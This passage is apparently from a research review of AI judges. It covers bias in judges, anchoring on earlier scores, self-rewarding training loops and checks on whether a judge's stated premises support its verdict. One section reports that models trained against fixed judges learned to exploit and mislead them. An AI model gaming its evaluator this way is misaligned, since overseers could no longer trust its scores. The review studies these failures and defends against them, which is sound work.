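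A model's initial belief should matter less when the steps of a problem constrain the answer. Reasoning raised Mistral's accuracy on algebra problems from 21.7% to 34.3%, but lowered it slightly on commonsense questions, from 71.1% to 69.0%. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to confirmation bias. A simpler explanation is that a model cannot do several steps of algebra at once, so it needs to write them down. All of this evidence is correlational, and none of the three models was trained to reason at length and reconsider.

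### Wrong first answers that survive reasoning

More recently, in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) asked models for an immediate answer, then for an answer after full reasoning, and counted how often a wrong first answer stayed the same. They used MMLU-Pro, MuSR (reasoning about short narratives) and DetectBench (finding implicit clues in a text).

| Model | Test | First answer wrong | Of these, same wrong answer after reasoning |
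|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro | 52.3% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | MuSR | 42.0% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | DetectBench | 43.5% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | MMLU-Pro | 41.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | MuSR | 37.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | DetectBench | 39.1% | 34.9% |

Qwen3-8B repeated its first mistake on about 26% of all MuSR questions (0.42 × 0.619). The model with ten times as many parameters made fewer first mistakes but repeated about the same share of them.

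The two answers match, but that does not show that the first caused the second. A misleading detail in the story could produce the same error twice, even if the model was not defending its first answer. Wrong answers are also more likely to match by chance when there are few options, and with only two, a model that is wrong twice has to give the same wrong answer. To show causation, an experimenter would have to plant different first answers and see whether the final answers followed them.

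### Recognising contrary evidence without revising

A model might keep a wrong conclusion because it does not recognize that new evidence counts against that conclusion. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested this by asking about the evidence and the conclusion separately.

DERELAB generates conversations about rules that hold by default but have exceptions. In an invented example, kitylus are normally striped and Atool is a kitylu, so the model should say that Atool is striped. The next message says that Atool belongs to a variety without stripes, so the model should now say that Atool is not striped. The names are nonsense words, so a model can't answer from memory. A program works out the correct answer after every message.

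After each new fact, the model judges whether the claim holds (yes, no or unknown) and whether the fact strengthened the claim, weakened it or had no effect. Sadhu and colleagues looked at turns where the model's previous answer was yes and the new fact defeated the claim. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled the fact as weakening the claim on 95.4% of these turns, but gave the correct answer about the claim itself on only 20.3%.

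Their main measure of bias compares these turns with ones where the new fact supported the claim:

bias gap = accuracy after supporting evidence − accuracy after contrary evidence

Both accuracies are for the first question, measured after the model had just said yes. GPT-5-mini's gap was 0.67, so it was right about 87% of the time after supporting evidence. GPT-5.1 had the largest gap, 0.94, and revised correctly on 3.5% of the turns that required a revision.

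The gap is a crude measure because the correct answer after supporting evidence is always to keep the answer yes. A model that said yes to everything would have a gap of 1 without weighing any evidence. "Weakened" and "still yes" can also both be true in ordinary speech, although the rules of these puzzles make the second answer wrong. A model's errors on single turns may not last. Among conversations where the correct answer changed, GPT-5-mini kept its initial answer in only 2%, compared with 48% for Qwen3-32B without extended thinking.

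The recognition scores also deserve some scepticism. Like GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.1-70B scored much higher on the effect of the evidence (85.1%) than on the claim (14.9%). But it also answered "weakening" for 83.9% of negative-sounding facts that changed nothing because the claim had already failed, so it may have been reacting to negative wording. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect before the claim, recognition dropped from 97.0% to 26.4% for Gemma-4-31B and from 80.3% to 41.4% for Qwen3-32B. These models apparently needed to work on the claim before they could identify how the evidence affected it.

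Qwen3-32B, the only model tested both with and without extended thinking, had a gap of 0.670 without it and 0.008 with it. But extended thinking doesn't remove the gap in every reasoning model. GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, and its gap was almost exactly the same as Qwen3-32B's without thinking.

### From answering questions to judging answers

A judge that decides whether 91 is correct is answering a question, so the two stages Wan and colleagues describe could apply to it, with the verdict in place of the answer. But a model answering a commonsense question leans toward an answer because of its training, while a judge can also be influenced by the candidate answer it is given, and Zhou's experiments showed that this influence can be strong. DERELAB most closely resembles a judge that hears objections one at a time, as in a debate with a critic, which is a different task from reading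 everything at once. The question-answering studies therefore give good reasons to look for these errors in judges, but their percentages are weak evidence of how often judges make them.

One experiment by Shen and Yao comes closer to judging. They took cases where Qwen3-8B had become confident of one answer midway through its reasoning and finished with another, then had it choose between the two, with the candidates anonymised and their order balanced. It chose the later answer in 97.7% of cases on MuSR and 95.1% on MMLU-Pro. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose correctly 0% and 6.7% of the time. (The percentages imply about 18 such questions on MuSR and 15 on MMLU-Pro, so the exact rates are shaky.)

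Here the model favours whichever conclusion has more reasoning behind it, rather than its first answer. When three other models read both full lines of reasoning and voted, they favoured the later answer almost as often, so self-preference can't be the whole explanation. Giving them summaries of equal length instead reduced their preference for the later answer to 69.8% on MuSR and 61.7% on MMLU-Pro. They then picked more of the correct early answers but missed more of the correct late ones, and their overall accuracy rose slightly on one test and fell on the other.

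### Listing both sides and choosing one

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) found that judges in fact-checking can also overrule evidence they have recognised. The judge reads a claim and some evidence, then returns one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. For example, one claim says that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The dataset's verdict is "conflicting evidence", but a panel of three judges returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

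Xu calls it a cherry-pick override when a judge returns "supported" or "refuted" on a claim that the dataset marks as conflicting. On 150 such claims, GPT-5.6 Terra did so 44 times, Claude Sonnet 5 45 times, gpt-oss-120b 72 times and Mistral Small 4 32 times. The judges received evidence that human annotators had already collected, so they can't have missed the opposing evidence because of a poor search. The prompt also encouraged "conflicting" verdicts by describing when to use them, instructing judges not to collapse mixed evidence into one direction, and giving three worked examples. With a neutral prompt that only named and briefly defined the four verdicts, the override rates rose to between 59% and 64%.

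Xu tested whether the judges had detected the conflict by querying each one again in a fresh context, with the claim and the evidence but without its earlier verdict. Each judge had to state whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and quote a passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified both sides in 29 of its 44 overrides, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of its 45. On claims with one-sided evidence that they had judged correctly, they reported two sides only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively.

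The other two judges failed a check that Xu had set in advance. When asked the fresh question, a judge had to detect the conflict in at least 70% of the claims for which it had itself returned "conflicting", and these two detected it in only 56% and 54%. The test is therefore inconclusive for them. For the two judges that passed, it shows that they could detect the conflict when asked about it, but not that they detected it while deciding.

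Xu then had the judges list the supporting and refuting evidence first, and showed them their own list when asking for a verdict. The table covers the claims each judge handled under both procedures. The fourth column counts the overrides that remained after listing where the judge had listed evidence against its own verdict.

| Judge | Overrides, ordinary procedure | Overrides after listing | Opposing evidence on its own list | Wrong "conflicting" verdicts on one-sided evidence, before and after listing |
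|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 18.0% | 18 of 27 | 9.0%, 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.2% | 22.1% | 23 of 33 | 5.1%, 8.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.3% | 38.9% | 27 of 58 | 4.0%, 4.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.6% | 25.0% | 13 of 37 | 18.0%, 13.0% |

Listing the evidence reduced overrides for three judges, but part of the gain was spurious. GPT-5.6 Terra made 17 fewer overrides but 11 more false reports of conflict, so much of its gain came from answering "conflicting" more often. Only gpt-oss-120b improved with no measurable downside. Mistral corrected 14 of its 32 overrides but made 19 new ones, a net rise too small to distinguish from chance.

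When these judges overruled evidence on their own lists, the median number of opposing items was two. A person can reasonably decide that two objections don't outweigh the rest of the evidence, so an opposing item on the list isn't proof of bad reasoning. These cases count as errors because the dataset labels the claims "conflicting", but that label is itself uncertain. In a trial with 20 claims, two human reviewers never agreed that a claim should keep the label.

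Another possible cause, besides confirmation bias, is that the judges may tend to avoid verdicts that take no side. The same judges returned "supported" or "refuted" on 9% to 29% of the 35 claims that lacked enough evidence, where there was no opposing side to suppress. Xu also switched off or minimised extended reasoning, and in DERELAB extended reasoning nearly closed Qwen3-32B's gap.

The judges had to write their reasoning before the verdict, and Xu's measurements for gpt-oss-120b show that the decision had already been made when the model reached the verdict word. The chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000, and in all 57 overrides in that run, "conflicting" was missing from the twenty most likely continuations. The verdict word only repeated the conclusion of the reasoning, so a developer won't find signs of doubt in its probabilities.

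### Changing the label and watching the explanation

If a judge's explanation comes from the texts it compares, changing a label beside those texts should not change the explanation. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this by having five judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters compare summaries under different labels. In most of the experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other by the same language model, but the labels could attribute one to a language model and the other to older summarising software.

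The experiment had five conditions: no labels, labels presented as true, the same labels swapped, a credible but meaningless badge, and swapped labels that the experimenters then corrected. Because the texts stayed the same, any systematic change had to come from the labels. The design therefore gives stronger evidence than a correlation between beliefs and reasoning would.

Tapwal and colleagues report the share of all movement in the verdicts that went the way the label favoured. For judges with an ordinary prompt, this share was 1.00 with the "true" labels and about 0 with the swapped ones. These results are hard to interpret because a share of 1.00 can describe a handful of changed verdicts or hundreds. The share near 0 is also puzzling, since a judge that favoured one label should have followed it when it moved to the other summary.

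After the correction, the same judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, so here they hardly defended their first conclusions. However, the announcement of a correction may have influenced them as much as the labels did.

Tapwal and colleagues measured how much the explanations changed when the verdict stayed the same. They turned each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and computed (1 − cosine similarity)/2, which is 0 for vectors pointing the same way and 1 for opposite ones. They report values of 0.75 to 0.81 and conclude that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations to match the labels. Those values imply a cosine similarity between −0.50 and −0.62, so two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries would have nearly opposite meanings. This is implausible and suggests a mistake in the scale or the calculation.

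A second score measures whether an explanation is closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other one. It was 0.43 for Mistral-7B, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B and at most 0.10 for the other models. Explanations that leaned towards neither label would average about 0.5, so these scores don't establish that the explanations followed the labels either.

When the experimenters padded one summary with redundant text, the explanations shifted by 0.14 to 0.18 under the ordinary prompt, and the probability of preferring the padded summary rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. Asking the judges to reason through a list of criteria made both effects larger, perhaps because a criterion such as completeness lets a judge justify rewarding length.

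In a stricter procedure that Tapwal and colleagues call proof-before-preference, the judge wrote notes with quotations, finalized them, and only then scored the summaries from the notes. With this procedure, the padding moved verdicts by at most 2 points and explanations by 0.08 to 0.11. Judges also declared ties on 82% to 94% of the near-identical pairs, which is sensible but leaves fewer preferences for a label or padding to shift. The study gives no confidence intervals for these effects.

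### A score left by an earlier judge

A judge can be drawn towards a conclusion it did not reach itself. Systems that revise an answer repeatedly often keep the last score in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how that score affects the next judgment. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, a hundred times in each condition at each of four randomness settings. In one condition, they saw only the task, the answer and the marking criteria. In another, they were also told that the text was a revision, which attempt it was, and a prior score, which the experimenters had drawn at random from below the acceptance threshold of 4.

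The added information lowered the average score for seven of the eight judges by more than the uncertainty in the estimates. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's scores dropped by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while the change for Llama-3.1-8B was indistinguishable from zero. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. The earlier score supposedly described a previous version, and the judge's task was to grade the current text, although trust in the earlier grader could justify some adjustment.

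On one creative-writing task, the size of the prior score made little difference. GPT-4.1 gave the digit 5 a probability of 0.926 without the extra information and almost 0 with it, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. The presence of a failing grade seems to have been enough. On a summarising task, however, its scores rose with the prior score. The extra information also included the attempt number and the mention of a revision, and the experiment can't fully separate their effects from that of the score.

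Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 human-labeled messages from a compliance system. An earlier classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it saw no earlier label and 11.3% when it saw the wrong one. The researchers then attached a wrong label to the 219 messages that the classifier had labeled correctly. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without the label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of those 167.

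Step-by-step reasoning did not reduce the influence of earlier scores on the judge. On the summarising task, it increased the drop in GPT-4.1's score from 0.43 to 0.63 points. A warning to ignore earlier scores left that drop at 0.46 points, but on the compliance messages it reduced the average loss of accuracy from 7.8 percentage points to zero. A developer would therefore have to test a warning on each model and task. Where the judge doesn't need the old score, leaving it out of the prompt is simpler.

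## What happens when a model's own verdict is its training reward

An old score left in a prompt misleads a judge for only one judgment. But when a model's verdict on its own answers is also its training reward, a wrong verdict changes the model that gives the next verdict. Developers still train this way because it needs no answer key or human graders.

### How a mistake earns its own reward

In self-rewarding training, as in Zhou's self-play experiments, a model writes several answers to a question, scores them itself, and is then updated to make the high-scoring answers more likely. Zhou's model judged each answer, but the score can also come from a vote, in which an answer scores 1 if it matches the model's most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. The most common answer then serves as the model's verdict, although the model never writes a critique.

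A widely used update rule, GRPO, compares the answers in a group with each other. The advantage of answer i, whose reward is rᵢ, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, which therefore affects the update only if the rewards depend on it.

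Suppose a model answers the pens problem with 91 in 50% of cases, 81 in 40% and 86 in 10%, so 91 wins the vote. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each update doubles the rewarded answer's share and then rescales all three shares to total 100%.

| | 91 (wrong) | 81 (right) | 86 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| After round 1 | 66.7% | 26.7% | 6.7% |
| After round 2 | 80% | 16% | 4% |
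| After round 3 | 88.9% | 8.9% | 2.2% |

After three rounds, the share of the model's answers that earn a reward has risen from 50% to 89%, while its accuracy has fallen from 40% to 9%. If the correct answer, 81, had started at 50%, the same updates would have raised its share to 89%, which is why self-rewarding training can work.

A softer reward slows the drift. If each answer's reward is its share of the votes (0.5 for 91, 0.4 for 81) and its weight grows in proportion to that reward, with a reward of 1 still doubling the weight, 91 rises only from 50% to about 53% in the first round.

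### Measuring the loop

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls this process a self-confirming loop and measures it with three quantities. Let r be the reward an answer received, r* the reward it should have received (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and r̃ the reward it would have received from its own model's answers alone.

- Reward noise: the average of |r − r*|
- Coupling: 1 − the average of |r − r̃|
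- Skew: U/O − a/(1 − a), where U is the average under-reward, O the average over-reward, and a the share of right answers

At the start of the pens example, the model wrongly gets a reward for every answer of 91 and wrongly gets none for every answer of 81, so the noise is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Coupling is 1, its maximum, because the reward comes entirely from the model's own votes.

The skew is the actual ratio of under-reward to over-reward (U/O) minus the ratio expected if right and wrong answers were misjudged equally often. A negative value means too much over-reward. With a vote as the reward, a single question can't produce a negative value, and for the pens the skew is 0.4/0.5 − 0.4/0.6 = 0.13. Combining questions can make it negative. Suppose a second question is added that the model answers correctly nine times in ten. The vote makes no errors there, so U/O is still 0.8, but accuracy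 over both questions is 65%, and equal error rates would give a ratio of 0.65/0.35 = 1.86. The skew is now 0.8 − 1.86 = −1.06.

The three problems make each other worse. Coupling gives the largest reward to the answer the model already favours. If that answer is wrong, the update makes it more common. This raises the noise (from 0.9 to 0.98 in the table) and makes a larger share of the errors over-rewards. U/O for the pens falls from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

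To separate these effects, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on synthetic arithmetic, using correct rewards that they deliberately corrupted. More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and enough of it made training collapse. At the same noise level, errors that followed the model's own predictions did much more damage than errors that did not. Over-rewarding also did more harm than under-rewarding, because it pushes the model towards a wrong answer instead of only weakening the push towards the right one.

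They also trained with the ordinary vote and used the answer key to repair some of its errors. Final accuracy was 57.6% with no repairs, 66.6% after removing a tenth of the undeserved rewards, 83.1% after removing half, and 96.0% after removing all of them. Restoring every missing reward gave only 74.8%. This comparison slightly favors removing undeserved rewards, because a wrong vote produces at least as many of them as missing ones, but the result agrees with the controlled experiment.

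### Pooling answers from several models

The remedy that Tan and colleagues propose trains two or more copies of a model side by side. Each copy answers every question, and the method averages the copies' shares for each answer. The reward then blends a hard vote with a soft one:

r = (1 − α) × (pooled share of this answer) + α × (1 if it is the pooled favourite, otherwise 0)

Here α is the group's confidence in its favourite answer, so a divided group gives partial credit to minority answers. The method also discards some answers before updating, and trains each copy on different questions so that the copies diverge. At the end it merges them into one model.

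The table compares this reward with others. The first two columns are averages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B over six competition-style mathematics tests, and the last is for Qwen2.5-1.5B on synthetic arithmetic.

| Training reward | Mathematics, average accuracy | Mathematics, at least one of 8 tries right | Arithmetic, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 25.7% | 54.8% | 41.5% |
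| Model judges its own answers | 13.4% | 22.5% | 48.3% |
| Majority vote of one model | 33.0% | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| Best earlier method without labels | 35.3% | 51.2% | 60.4% |
| Pooled answers | 37.5% | 52.8% | 71.5% |
| Answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% | 93.2% |

The headline figures of 6.2% better than the best earlier method and 3.6% worse than verified rewards are relative differences. On mathematics, the pooled reward is 2.2 percentage points ahead of that method and 1.4 points behind verified rewards. On arithmetic, it is still almost 22 points behind the answer key.

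The second column shows the loop most clearly. Every self-rewarding method left the model less likely to find the right answer in eight tries than before training, even when its average accuracy rose. Training had concentrated the models' output on their most likely answers, including wrong ones. The mathematics model trained on its own judgments did worse on both measures than it had without training, though the same kind of reward helped a little on arithmetic.

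Training against Zhou's panel of judges from three model families made the panel accept more wrong answers, even though it also pooled several models. The panel's members had less in common than Tan and colleagues' copies, which start from identical weights. The copies also stayed fairly similar during training. Their pooled answer was at most about 5 percentage points more accurate than the average copy's at the points in training that Tan and colleagues report, and 2 points more accurate by the end. So greater independence can't explain why pooling helped the copies.

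A better explanation is that the two groups combine different things. Zhou's judges all looked at the same candidate and voted to accept or reject it. Tan and colleagues pool answers, so support for wrong answers can be split among several while support for the right answer adds up. Suppose the correct answer is 81. One copy answers 91 half the time and 81 in 40% of cases, while another answers 106 half the time and 81 in 40%. Alone, each would reward its own mistake. Together they give 81 a share of 40% and the two mistakes 25% each, so 81 wins. If both copies preferred 91, pooling would still reward 91. If the second copy only had to say whether 91 looked right, its preference for 106 might never come up.

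Pooling is only part of the remedy. In Tan and colleagues' work, pooling alone raised accuracy on arithmetic from 57.4% to 67.6%. On the mathematics tests, a single model with the blended reward reached 36.0%, two thirds of the way from the ordinary vote to the full method. When the pooled favourite was wrong, the rewards used for training still had a noise of about 0.5, so the loop persists, though it is weaker.

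The method also needs answers that a program or another model can match. It scored 55.1% on MMLU-Pro when trained on general questions with such a matcher, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier method and 56.4% with reference answers.

### A model that rewards its own moral arguments

Arguments about a moral dilemma don't end in a number that can be matched, so a model that trains on its own verdicts has to judge their quality. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried this with a small Gemma-4 model. They drew 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic solver to check that each one, as encoded, forced a choice between two duties. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from one of five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism.

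The same model then compared all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie. The results became a strength score for each argument, and training favoured the stronger ones. The judge used the model's current weights, so it changed with every update.

The judge was instructed to assess, among other things, whether the premises were acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. Only its overall preference counted as the reward, so nothing tested whether it had assessed these well. The untrained judge agreed with human ratings on 78.5% of the argument pairs where its preference stayed the same after the order was changed, which is reasonable by ordinary standards.

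Training made "must" and "should" much more common in the arguments, and "because" and "even if" less common. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the model on questions outside the training set.

| Behaviour | Before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
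| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a situation | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model was more decisive and less sensitive to order, but no better at moral judgment on these tests. It also accepted the user's framing slightly more often, though the model scored that measure itself. When a larger Gemma model scored the replies, acceptance also rose, by 4.3 points (95% interval 1.5 to 7.0). But the larger model labelled 54.3% of the replies from before training as accepting the framing, compared with 5.2% for the smaller model, so the absolute rates are not very informative.

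De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts takes the easiest premise available, the one the user supplied. They haven't tested this directly, but it fits another of their results, in which four examples in the prompt, without any training, cut the order changes to 2.1% and raised framing acceptance to 29.0%. That result also suggests that a model can become both decisive and easily led without self-reward.

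Each version of the experiment ran once, on one model size, so the intervals cover variation between test questions but not between training runs. Two variants, one with computer-written dilemmas and one that also trained the model's hidden reasoning, showed the same split between consistency and judgment. No version used a fixed judge, so the study can't separate the effect of self-judging from the effect of rewarding persuasive-looking arguments in general.

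### Reasoning judges as rewards

Liu and colleagues did use fixed judges, though on general instructions instead of moral dilemmas. They trained other models against these judges, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The models still learned to exploit the score-only judges, and larger judges only delayed this. A model can therefore learn its judge's mistakes without sharing the judge's weights.

Reasoning judges gave a different result only under certain conditions. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

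| Fixed judge | Agreement with gold standard before use | Trained models' marks from the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores only | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, scores only, with a marking scheme for each question | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasons, taught by rewards alone | 86.0 | Fell |
| 8B, reasons, first imitated the gold standard's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |
| 4B, reasons, taught by rewards alone | 85.1 | Fell |
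| 4B, reasons, first imitated the gold standard's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |

Agreement on a fixed test poorly predicted how judges would perform in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge with a marking scheme had the highest agreement but failed in training, while a 4-billion-parameter judge with lower agreement succeeded. Longer reasoning helped. Judges that imitated short reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, led to worse exploitation than judges that averaged 200, and both did worse than judges that averaged about 980.

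"Succeeded" here still means learning to mislead the gold standard. The same approach also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which played no part in training. One of the resulting models, with only 8 billion parameters, beat the comparison model in about 90% of the creative-writing contests GPT-4.1 judged.

Liu and colleagues conclude that teaching a judge the reasoning behind verdicts matters more than teaching it the verdicts. Their results also fit a less encouraging explanation, in which a judge that copies the gold-standard judge's reasoning may copy its blind spots too. The two judges would then make the same mistakes, and their agreement would hide them.

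### What repeated agreement can show

If a judge changes its preference when two answers swap places, at least one of its verdicts is wrong, assuming that one answer really is better. After training, the moral-argument model gave steadier advice, but as a judge it changed its preference with the order on 38.5% of the human-rated pairs, up from 29.9%. At least 19% of its verdicts on those pairs were therefore wrong.

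Consistent verdicts don't show that a judge is reliable, since a judge that accepts every candidate never contradicts itself. When a judge decides the same case many times, the majority settles on the verdict it tends to give, whether or not that verdict is right. If each of seven independent runs is right with probability 0.7, the majority is right 87% of the time, but if each is right with probability 0.3, the majority is right only 13% of the time. Measuring agreement between runs can help identify cases where the judge is close to guessing, but it can't distinguish a reliable judge from one that is consistently wrong.

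It can still be a good training signal if the judge starts out mostly right. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, make the strongest case for this. They train a generative reward model to choose between two answers written by other models, with no human label in the reward. The reward model judges each pair eight times. Coding a preference for the first answer as −1 and for the second as +1, the training label is

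label = sign(average of the eight current verdicts + average of the earlier labels for this pair)

A verdict earns 1 for matching the label and −1 for contradicting it. If the two averages cancel out, no verdict on that pair earns a reward. A critique earns a bonus of 0.1 if it reaches the labelled verdict and closely resembles the other critiques in wording and meaning.

Training on self-made labels with a critique bonus raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy over five tests from 70.9% to 73.5%, compared with 72.5% after training on human labels and 71.7% with a simple majority vote. All four models tested scored 1.0 to 1.6 points higher with this method than with human labels. Without the bonus, self-made labels gave Qwen3-8B 72.2%, slightly less than human labels did. Liang and colleagues didn't try the bonus with human labels, so the comparison doesn't show that self-made labels are better.

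Training started favourably, with 80% of the labels already correct, and that share rose to 91.5% after 320 steps. Deleting the remaining wrong labels and retraining changed the average by only 0.2 points. Liang and colleagues also used human labels when preparing the data, to remove the pairs that the model judged correctly all eight times.

The average of earlier labels was the most valuable component, and removing it caused a 3.2-point drop. It also makes first conclusions harder to reverse. If all the earlier labels for a pair favour the first answer, their average is −1, and even eight current verdicts for the second answer only bring the sum to 0, so the label can't reverse in that round. With 80% of the labels correct at the start, this mostly preserves correct labels, but on a task where the judge usually starts out wrong, it would preserve the mistakes.

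The critique bonus has a similar limit, since critiques can resemble each other by repeating the same false premise. Liang and colleagues also measured their reward models only on fixed tests and did not train another model against them. Liu and colleagues' judges differed at that training step.

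## Checking whether the stated premises are enough for the verdict

A sufficiency check tests whether someone who accepts a judge's premises, but doesn't know its verdict, would reach the same verdict from them. Rewarding agreement, as Liang and colleagues do, doesn't test whether the judge's reasons lead to its verdict. Developers can use the check's result to hold back weakly supported verdicts, or as an extra reward when they train a judge.

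### The procedure

The check has five steps, which different studies supply between them.

1. Split the rationale into premises that each make a single claim, and add nothing that the judge left out.
2. Delete every premise that restates the verdict.
3. Hide the verdict itself.
4. Give the remaining premises to a separate checker and ask which verdict follows from them alone: accept, reject or neither.
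5. Compare the checker's answer with the judge's verdict.

Suppose a judge accepts 91 in the pens problem and writes: "The shop starts with 12 × 8 = 96 pens. It gives away 15. The candidate's working is easy to follow, and its final figure is the number of pens left." The last claim restates that 91 is right, so step 2 deletes it. That leaves the checker with the 96 starting pens, the 15 given away, the clear working and the candidate's answer of 91. It subtracts, gets 81 and answers "reject", which exposes the false positive. If the judge had written only that the working is easy to follow, the checker would have answered "neither".

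A model that extracts premises from an argument can also fill gaps in the reasoning. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of decisions under written rules, therefore has a model extract the claims without supplying missing reasoning. A program then checks them without using a language model.

Without step 2, the worst rationales would get the best marks. *RORA* (2024) makes this objection to earlier ways of scoring explanations, which can give a high score to a bad rationale that states the label a model has to predict. A rationale can also leak the label in subtler ways. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) gave a classifier only the words that people had marked as their reason for a label. On E-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the classifier was right almost every time, probably because the choice of words gave the label away. A word like "unfortunately" in a judge's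 rationale could give away the verdict in the same way.

Hiding the verdict prevents the kind of anchoring that Kapetanovic and colleagues found when GPT-4.1 saw a wrong earlier label. A separate checker is useful even when it is the same model in a fresh context. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) found that models often write proofs containing false inferences that they reject when shown them in isolation.

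It is harder to decide whether the checker should see the question. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) examined models that predict a label from a rationale alone, and treated the rationale's sufficiency without the original input as an assumption to test. A checker that sees the question can solve it and ignore the premises, but one that doesn't may make little sense of a premise like "It gives away 15". Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) reported a similar problem in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. A judge without any source material wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question, and 20% when it saw only the answer. They suspect that the question led the judge to form its own answer and grade against it, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

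One remedy is to run the checker twice, with and without the premises. Hase and colleagues used this idea in leakage-adjusted simulatability, which *REV* (2022) describes. For a judge, the measure would be

gain = share of verdicts the checker recovers with the premises − share it recovers without them

The method computes this gain separately for rationales that leak the label and for those that don't, then averages the two results. In an invented example, a checker recovers 60% of verdicts from the questions alone. It recovers 100% when given the 80 leaky rationales and 65% when given the 20 clean ones. The ordinary average gain is 33 points and the adjusted one is 22.5, but the gain from clean rationales alone is only 5. If every rationale leaks, the adjusted score is undefined.

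### Three kinds of checker

| Checker | How it decides | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Reads the premises and says which verdict follows | Fills gaps in the argument without reporting them |
| Entailment classifier or graph | Scores whether one text follows from another | Treats paraphrase as unsupported |
| Formal solver | Searches for a case where the premises hold and the verdict fails | Depends on a translation into logic |

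The wording of the question matters a great deal when the judge is a language model. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three models rate explanations of why a system had denied a request, in cases where the denial had several causes. An explanation that names one of the causes is correct, but someone who fixes only that cause will still be refused. When the prompt asked whether the reasons were true, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. Those ratings barely separated the explanations that would have led to approval from the rest. Their AUROC, the chance of rating a randomly chosen explanation of the first kind above one of the second, was 0.56 to 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5.

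The same prompt also asked whether acting on the explanation would work. On that question, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, Gemma-4-31B 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67. A developer should therefore ask the checker what follows from the premises rather than whether the reasons are good. Qwen's lower score shows that the developer also has to test the checker on cases with known answers.

An entailment classifier is a small model trained to predict whether a statement follows from a text. When it scores one text and statement pair at a time, it can be wrong with high confidence. Kumar and colleagues tested such a model on claims from answers that assistants had written from retrieved passages. The median entailment score was 0.986 for claims containing a marked error and 0.995 for claims from error-free answers. Scoring one pair at a time, the model found 64% of the errors.

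Kumar and colleagues then assembled the same model's judgments into a graph. The nodes are the requirements, the sentences of evidence and the claims in the answer, and the edges record support, conflict, coverage and how specific a claim is. A program searches the graph for patterns that indicate an error and lists the evidence behind each one. On 390 answers, the graph method found 92.7% of the errors, and a language-model judge given the same source found 91.5%. The graph method produced 5.6 false positives per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 for the judge.

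On summaries, which paraphrase their source, the graph flagged 96% of the bad ones and 92% of the good ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Judges also paraphrase constantly in their rationales, so the graph may have the same problem there. These tests also compared claims with sources, which is closer to checking whether premises are supported than whether they are sufficient, so how well a graph would connect premises to a verdict is still unknown.

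A formal solver checks whether a verdict follows from the premises by looking for a case in which the premises are true and the verdict is wrong. If there is no such case, the verdict follows. In the pens example, let L be the number of pens left. The premises give L = 12 × 8 − 15, and accepting the answer 91 requires L = 91. No value of L satisfies both, so the verdict to reject 91 follows. If the only premise is that the steps are clear, L could be 91 or 81, so neither verdict follows.

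### VeriCoT, a check with a formal solver

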